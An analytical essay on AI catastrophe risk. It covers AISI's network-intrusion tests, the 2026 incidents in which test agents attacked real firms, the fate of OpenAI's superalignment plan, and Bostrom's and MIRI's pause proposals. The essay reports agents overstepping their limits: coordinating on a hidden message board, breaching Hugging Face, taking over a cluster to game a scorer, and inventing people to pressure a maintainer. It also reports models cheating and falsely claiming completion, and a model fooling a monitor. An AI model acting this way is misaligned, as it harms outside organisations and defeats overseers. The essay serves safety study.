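AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has security software and no deliberate way in. AISI expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken in on every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

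The result has important limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models better access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency often sees.

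Using a lag of four to six months, Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, so early 2027 is a reasonable guess. Defenders' first head start ended when GLM-5.3's weights were published, and the second began within about a week of that. Defenders still working through the flaws found with Mythos Preview must already prepare for attackers with a more capable model.

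### Many draws that people can survive

These dates describe a window for misuse. AISI told the models to attack, so its results measure their ability and don't show whether they would attack without being asked. Some AI agents did attack without being asked in 2026, but those cases need separate evidence.

The harm from each attack is also usually limited. Suppose criminals carry out 10,000 serious attacks a year, each causing $10 million of damage and carrying a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. The yearly damage is $100 billion, but the yearly risk of catastrophe is only about 1%. A company can restore its files after an attack and tell others how the attacker got in, which makes the next attack harder. People couldn't recover or learn from the failure in this way if a misaligned AI permanently took control.

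We may learn more about misaligned AI from the timing of the spread than from the damage. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market, yet in under five months an open model from Z.ai came close to it at building attacks. That is no longer than AISI's figure for the usual lag. Z.ai said in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that it had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. A rule that applied only to the largest initial training runs would not have stopped this.

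This doesn't show that holding back a dangerous system is useless, because followers had other systems to learn from while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. By July 2026, four publicly available closed models had finished "The Last Ones".

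## AI agents that acted without authorization in 2026: what counts as a draw

In AISI's hacking tests, models attacked simulated networks on the testers' instructions. In 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. None of these incidents strictly counts as a draw, because nobody has shown that any of the agents could have caused a catastrophe. But they are the best evidence so far of how real draws might go wrong, and they show how hard draws are to count.

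### What the agents did

The largest incident began at OpenAI, which started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym on 8 July. In this test, each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Three investigators from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used a message board that one agent had set up, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks with no permitted solution. They were looking for records at Hugging Face that would help them trick the program that scored their answers.

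According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used login details from one of them to break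 into a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

All four happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet, but a setup mistake gave them access. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes a similar case involving Meta.

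AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to push the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

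### Three developers or 700 agents

The number of failures in these incidents depends on the unit.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Developers whose models acted without authorisation | 3 |
| Organisations that ran the tests | 3 |
| Incidents, as the organisations disclosed them | 8 |
| Runs or agents that acted without authorisation | about 720 |
| Runs or agents that might have done so | over 160,000 |

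If each unit carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk would be 0.3% for three developers, 0.8% for eight incidents and 51% for 720 agents, and catastrophe would be practically certain with 160,000. Each unit needs its own estimate of the per-draw risk, because combining the risk for one unit with the count for another can give almost any answer.

Counts of press reports or database entries are even less reliable. The OECD's public list of AI incidents has at least three entries for the Anthropic break-ins: *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

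If a draw is a decision to run a system, OpenAI made one when it started the test, or perhaps three, since it launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. This is probably the most useful unit, because people can decide differently. It also puts agents that act together in the same draw. Suppose OpenAI started 20,000 agents, which would mean 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. If every agent had independently had a 3.5% chance of attacking, even a test with 1,000 agents would almost certainly include an attack. But Anthropic's first search found only six such runs among 141,006. The message board probably explains much of the difference. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

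If each decision counts as a draw, nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many comparable decisions ended well. Developers mostly publish the number of runs instead.

Rates per run also vary widely. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8%), while Anthropic's six such runs were one in 23,500, a rate almost 2,000 times lower. AISI had set a very hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. The 8% is also an average over models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

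Whether an agent acts without authorization depends as much on the task as on the model. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task they had solved before. If OpenAI had removed the tasks that nobody could solve, it might have prevented most of the trouble.

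### Failures with common causes

The three developers in the table shared a contractor, Irregular, among other things, so their failures were less separate than they appear. A fictional company in one of Irregular's tests had the same name as a real website, and models from several developers attacked that website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the problem Anthropic had reported on 30 July and denies that they are materially separate incidents. EDRM (2026) reports that Irregular gives the same explanation for Meta's case. Irregular has an interest in a low count, and it attributes the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different ones. Even so, one contractor's mistakes clearly led to failures at several developers.

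Runs of the same test can also affect each other. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so even models from competing companies didn't fail independently. AISI therefore warns that the 19 actions it reported were not separate incidents.

Statisticians allow for such links by asking how many independent observations a group is worth. If m runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, then for estimating a rate they are worth

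m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. AISI gives no value for ρ. If it were 0.2 for Mythos 5, the model's 43 runs would be worth fewer than five independent ones, and its true rate could be far from 21%.

Similar training is a common cause that better contractors wouldn't remove. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more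 than several of Anthropic's public models. Still, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the way Mythos 5 had explained away evidence that its targets were real.

Safeguards can also fail together with the models they are meant to check. Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, and those that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. They could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

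### What the companies changed

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents had left each other unauthorised messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, a security team repaired the faults it knew about, rebuilt the affected system and allowed the tests to resume, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

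The public disclosure on 21 July had a much larger effect. Two days later, Anthropic began its search and stopped all its hacking tests. It told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular then told OpenAI about the attack on the website. One company's admission thus helped to reveal failures at others.

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and that Anthropic then became the second major AI developer to disclose a pause. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. Anthropic had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed most of this training, as well as its internal and external hacking tests, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending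 a manual review or better monitoring.

When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task has a solution and to tell the model explicitly what it may attack.

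A two-week pause removes only about 4% of a year's draws, so its value depends mostly on how much safer the later draws become. The pauses delayed more capable models only briefly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

### Whether later draws are safer

These events give little reason to rely on developers' restraint. Between January and July, models from three of the richest and most experienced companies attacked outsiders in tests that were supposed to make AI safer. The companies also didn't catch every failure promptly. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that an April incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident remained unknown for about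 seven months. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked hadn't noticed anything either.

Outsiders can count only the failures that somebody finds and reports. Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed. This is reassuring about Anthropic, but not about developers that have never run such a search.

There is also evidence that the risk per run has fallen. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one. Even at the lower rate, Anthropic could expect as many harmful actions as before if it put nearly three times as many agents into such situations.

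OpenAI found that agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. These results suggest that simple precautions can prevent many failures of this kind if developers apply them to every test.

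A single good outcome is weak evidence of improvement. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack without being told to. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The companies that investigated their failures have probably made them less likely to recur, but it is much less clear that the average risk across all developers has fallen. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A company that downloads one of these open models may not monitor it or intend to report failures. As more draws come from such companies, the average risk per draw could rise even while the leading companies become safer.

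### From minor failures to catastrophe

AISI's 8% is how often agents acted without authorisation in a test that made this unusually likely. The probability that an agent causes a catastrophe is lower, because the agent would also have to be capable of irreversible harm and get past everyone who tried to stop it. If the chance of meeting both those conditions is one in a thousand, the risk is about one in 12,000 per run, but if it is one in a million, the risk is about one in 12 million. We can't tell from the incidents which figure is closer.

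The absence of a catastrophe is also hard to interpret. If 141,006 independent runs have produced none, we can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the risk is below about one in 47,000 per run. But this limit applies only to similar models in similar tests, not to a more capable successor. And if minor failures become rarer, it may be because systems have become better at hiding them, the reason Carlsmith gave for warning shots.

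The agents' motives matter too. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents came closer to what researchers fear from misaligned AI, because some collected access and login details that might help the whole group. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

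The investigation at OpenAI did not cover whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so that remains unknown. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer this question and to find out whether a developer's fixes address the root causes. If the fixes don't, a later model could have the same fault and be capable of far more harm.

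## OpenAI's four-year target: how long alignment might take

Monitoring and better-designed tests may make incidents like those of 2026 rarer, but they don't give an AI the goals its developers intended. In July 2023, OpenAI set a four-year target for solving the core technical problems of aligning AI far smarter than people. It planned to have AI do much of the research.

### The plan of July 2023

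OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted it had no way to control one. Its existing methods depended on people judging an AI's answers, which they can't do reliably when the AI is much smarter than they are.

The team wanted to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the AI's work and align more and more capable systems, up to superintelligence. To check whether it could trust the first automated researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate its work, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether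 its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

If the team had met its deadline and superintelligence had arrived in 2029, the solution would have been ready about two years early. But the plan required a human-level AI researcher before anyone had solved the problem, and thousands of copies of it might already have been dangerous. In that case the window would have opened when the copies started work and closed only when they had aligned a successor and other developers had adopted the method. OpenAI meant to share its results widely and help align other companies' models, which might have sped up adoption.

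### How the team ended

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. They also said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

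One source said nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or just 1% or 2% at first, with most of the 20% coming in the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total tripled, 5% of the 2023 amount would be less than 2% of the new total.

OpenAI's leaders said they would put more weight on testing the models they were developing. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left that summer, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Leike and Kirchner have since published research on automated alignment at Anthropic, so work on the plan continued after the team ended.

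OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared ten months before the deadline and does not mention it. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned, fully self-improving AI, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Its new target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also do alignment research. This was the main tool of the 2023 plan, and it is now due eight months after that plan's deadline for solving the whole problem.

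By its own measurements, OpenAI already has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In June 2026, 218 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus answered the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* with a 1% chance that it would do so by the end of June 2027. The forecast is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because the team that would have made the announcement no longer exists.

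### What automation could save

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than researchers to test them. If 500 people would need ten years to finish the remaining work, adding AI agents equal to another 4,500 people could reduce that to one year, provided the work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, because experiments have to follow one another or people have to check the results, the total is 1.9 years. If all this work falls inside the window, a hazard of 5% a year would give a cumulative risk of 39% over the ten years without agents and 9% over the 1.9 years with them. The agents would reduce the risk by less if they also bring forward the date when others can build dangerous AI.

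In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported how well AI agents do one part of alignment work. The researchers chose ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five public tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The researchers forbade the agents to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and discarded any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

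For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The researchers submitted 30 proposals for seven of the ten faults. For each of these faults, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best proposal, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

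The contest was unfair to the researchers, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of it was luck. Frontier laboratories may also employ stronger researchers than those who took part.

A smaller experiment was closer to OpenAI's original plan because a weaker model trained a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to score 65% in simulated audits for the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the weaker model is only two points below the stronger one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result provides little evidence about supervising an AI far more capable than its supervisor.

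The larger limitation is that people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them. An agent can't improve its score on a fault nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI saw cheating increase. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which fits the results better.

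Harder faults may also take much longer to study. A researcher can test 336 methods on one chip in a week if each training run takes 30 minutes, but only one if the fault takes a week of agent work to appear. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment research will speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

### Trusting the researcher

The plan looks circular because people need a trustworthy AI to solve alignment but can't be sure an AI is trustworthy until they have solved it. Its supporters hope to avoid this by starting with an AI weak enough for people to check. That AI helps establish that a slightly stronger one is safe, and the stronger one then does the same for the next.

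In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that the chain could break even if none of the AIs is secretly working against people. Someone eventually has to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next system is safe. Experts can be badly wrong about this, and they can't safely find out by deploying the system. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss.

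Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult, because the tests can all fail for the same reason. If five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if they are independent, but perhaps 1 in 10 if they rest on the same false assumption. When many copies of one model do the research, their work is particularly likely to share assumptions.

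If each handover to a stronger AI carries a 5% chance that people wrongly approve a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten handovers is 40%. The chance per handover may rise above 5% after the first mistake, because a misaligned AI is then doing the safety research.

Current models sometimes cut corners when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they selected depended on cheating. But in eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their work, and the final check for cheating used Opus 4.8, the same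 model as the agents.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train an AI on judgements that people can check and rely on it to do equally well on those they can't, or they could break hard judgements into parts that people can check. OpenAI's 2023 plan included both, but neither is reliable yet. Until one is, agents can take over many experiments while people make the final judgements. That would still save time, but judging could be the part that stays slow, like the slow tenth of the work in the earlier example, and it could take up much more than a tenth.

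### Published estimates

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the gap between the first dangerous AI and robust alignment. Most figures are for the total time alignment research will take, whether or not dangerous AI exists yet. Others are for the length of the take-off, roughly how long researchers could work with human-level AI before facing superintelligence.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk would be close to zero after 50 years, in 2072. The gap between dangerous AI arriving and that date would be 42 years if it arrived in 2030, or 12 years if it arrived in 2060. McAleese calls his numbers very uncertain.

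The closest thing to a direct forecast of the gap between buildable and alignable AI is a thinly traded prediction market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*. Its traders give a 35% chance that leading AI researchers and leading AIs will agree on a clear plan for safe further development within a year of AGI. They could agree on a plan without having a working solution, and a few traders can easily move the estimate.

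| What it measures | Author and date | Start | End | Years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | MIRI, 2017 | AGI of a kind that is hard to align | The same AGI, aligned | Several | Judgement |
| Gap | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, 2025 | Agent-4 | OpenBrain's first aligned AI | 0.3 | Scenario |
| Gap | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, 2025 | Agent-4 | Only treaty-compliant AI in both countries | Just over 1 | Scenario |
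| Gap | *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, undated | AGI | Agreement on a safe plan | 35% chance of 1 or less | Small market |
| Total research time | *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, 2022 | 2022 | Risk of about 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Judgement |
| Total research time | Yudkowsky, 2022 | Not stated | Alignment solved, given unlimited retries | Under 100 | Judgement |
| Total research time | OpenAI, 2023 | July 2023 | Core technical problems solved | 4 | Company target |
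| Total research time | MIRI, 2025 | 2025 | Alignment solved | Possibly several generations | Judgement |
| Time available | Expert survey, 2014 | AI that can do most jobs | Superintelligence | 10% chance of 2 or less, 75% of 30 or less | Survey medians |
| Time available | Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, 2022 | AGI | Superintelligence | 0.5 | Forecasters' median |
| Time available | Metaculus, 2026 | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | 2.3 | Forecasters' median |

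None of the figures for the gap comes from data. There appears to be no expert survey on how long it will last, and no published estimate of when defences would hold permanently against misaligned AI. The lags of a few months between closed and open models measure how fast a capability spreads, so they can't supply the missing data.

Metaculus forecasters expect a gap. In April 2022, they gave a 10% chance that researchers would solve the control problem before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI in check. On *Will the control problem be solved*, a similar Metaculus question with a less demanding definition of AGI, the median forecast was 1% in December 2024. Neither forecast gives the length of the gap.

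The time available is hardly more certain. The median forecast on the question behind the table's last row, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 28 in 2026. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts still ranged from 8 months to almost ten years.

### What would count as solved

The end date also depends on what "solved" means. The strictest standard would be a mathematical proof that a system will never seek power against people's wishes. Such a proof would require exact definitions of "power" and "wishes" and a description of the world in which the system acts, and it would be only as good as those definitions. A developer that insisted on a proof might wait indefinitely while its competitors went ahead.

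A tested method is easier to get, but how long it takes depends on how rare failures must be. Suppose each trial is one day of realistic work by one copy of an AI. To be 95% confident that serious misbehaviour occurs on fewer than one day in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials with no serious misbehaviour, which 1,000 copies can complete in three days. If the limit is one day in a million, the same copies need more than eight years. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the AI can't tell the two apart.

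The third possibility is a safety case that outsiders accept. OpenAI chose a version of this in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), forecasters estimate what share of those experts will consider the available techniques sufficient. The median forecast fell from 30% in March 2025 to 20% by June 2026. If "solved" requires a majority of experts to agree, these forecasters (only 25 in 2025) don't expect alignment to be solved by 2029. Outside approval guards against a company's bias in favour of its own product, but much less against errors that the whole field shares.

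Whoever decides also has to choose an acceptable level of risk. The table starts from McAleese's 50% risk in 2022 and shows when it falls to each of three possible limits. One column uses his steady decline, and the other assumes that the easiest discoveries come first, so the risk halves every five years.

| Acceptable risk | One percentage point less each year | Halving every five years |
|---|---|---|
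| 10% | 2062 | 2034 |
| 1% | 2071 | 2050 |
| 0.1% | 2072 | 2067 |

McAleese thinks diminishing returns are possible, but guesses that other factors, such as a growing number of researchers, roughly cancel them out. The forecasts in Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) look more like diminishing returns. They put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% in the 2030s, 16% between 2040 and 2059, and 15% in the last four decades of the century. Worlds where AGI arrives late may differ in other ways, so research alone may not explain the decline. But if the risk levels off near 15%, it won't fall even to the 10% limit this century.

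If the risk halves every five years, a developer willing to accept a 10% risk would call alignment solved more than 16 years before one that insisted on 1%.

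## Bostrom's short pause and MIRI's long halt: two proposals to change the window

A developer can't choose an acceptable level of risk without knowing how much harm waiting would do. Bostrom's calculation weighs the chance that superintelligence kills everyone against the deaths it could prevent. He concludes that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it. MIRI wants governments to halt development well before anyone reaches that capability, possibly for decades.

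### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. People alive now have about 40 years left on average without it, but he supposes it would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

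If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about the same as 40 years for certain. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the risk would have to be below 33%.

Waiting is often better than either, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let P be the probability that the launch kills everyone, and suppose that P falls at a continuous rate k. The best moment to launch comes when

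kP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is how fast waiting makes the launch safer. The first term on the right is the rate at which people who would have survived the launch die before it happens. The small correction m₁ accounts for the life that people enjoy while they wait. Solving for P gives

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

Once the risk has fallen to this level, waiting longer loses more life than it saves. Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix by maximising life expectancy directly.

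Suppose the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, so that k is 0.693. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to 3.4%, which takes 3.9 years. The table shows what different delays would mean for an average person alive today.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Chance of living until the launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
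| 2 years | 12.5% | 95% | 83% |
| 3.9 years | 3.4% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 years | 0.05% | 78% | 78% |
| 20 years | Almost none | 61% | 61% |

The best delay depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the developer then launches at a risk of 19%. At 1% a year, waiting helps so little that the developer should launch at once, at a risk of 50%.

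Other assumptions matter most when safety improves slowly. In Bostrom's tables, if people value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the best delay in the 1% case rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. When the risk halves every year, the best delay stays between three and four years under all these assumptions.

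### Whose deaths count, and how many

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day also gives a rate close to 0.75%.

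The two rates differ because most people are fairly young. A constant rate of 2.5% correctly gives an average of 40 more years, but the actual rate starts much lower and rises as people age. The condition for the best launch date depends only on the death rate at that date, so Carlsmith's figure is better for a pause of a few years.

Carlsmith also objects that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. He suggests treating civilisation like one of Bostrom's patients, with a yearly risk of roughly 0.1% of dying from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or some other cause besides AI. Bostrom's formula gives much longer delays with Carlsmith's two rates, again starting from a launch risk of 50%.

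| Yearly risk while waiting | Best delay if the launch risk halves yearly | Best delay if it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 3.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.75% (current death rate) | 5.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% (end of civilisation, AI excluded) | 8.4 years | 38 years |

The 20-year figure is too high, because the death rate of people alive today would rise well above 0.75% in that time. The last row assumes that a safe superintelligence removes all other dangers. Even so, the choice of whom to count can change the answer by a factor of four, so Bostrom's case for a short pause depends heavily on his person-affecting standard. He acknowledges that his earlier work, which took the impersonal perspective, found that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

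The yearly risk could also change during the wait. If AI makes it easier to create biological weapons, each year of delay becomes more dangerous. If medicine cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, with fewer lives lost over that time than in ten years under present conditions.

Another objection is that the model treats a risk to everyone like any other risk of death. Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. The formula then gives the same result for a 50% chance of extinction as for a launch that is certain to kill half of all people and spare the rest. Many people would refuse the second option, however much it raised average life expectancy. Bostrom allows for some caution about gambling with one's life, but this lengthens most of the delays only modestly. He also says the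 analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### A pause once the system exists

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system, because they can test it instead of guessing how it will work, increase its abilities slowly, and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows again because the easiest improvements come first.

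In one of Bostrom's examples, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year over the five years before the system exists, reaching 30%. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and 10% a year after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk from 30% to 15%. At the earlier rate of 10% a year, the same reduction would have taken more than six years.

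In this model, time spent with the finished system is so valuable that reaching it sooner can be worthwhile. In the example, if the risk starts at 20% and the developer can skip the first five years, it should do so, then pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Following it would open the window five years earlier but make research inside the window more productive.

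The rates in this example are assumptions. AI agents like those of Chen and colleagues might enlarge the burst of progress, though perhaps not on faults that nobody can measure yet. Bostrom therefore also considers a developer that launches early if tests go well and waits if they go badly. In this version, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe still passes each test 80% of the time, so the tests mainly catch far riskier systems.

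A larger problem is that the model has only one launcher. Five independent launches, each with a 3.4% risk, would carry a cumulative risk of 16%.

A leader with competitors can pause only as long as its lead lasts. In the example, a four-month lead is just long enough for the fastest stage of safety research, which lowers the risk from 30% to about 20%. To pause for the full 1.3 years, the leader would need every rival less than 16 months behind to hold back too. If one of them launches first at a risk of 30%, the risk is the same as if the leader had never paused.

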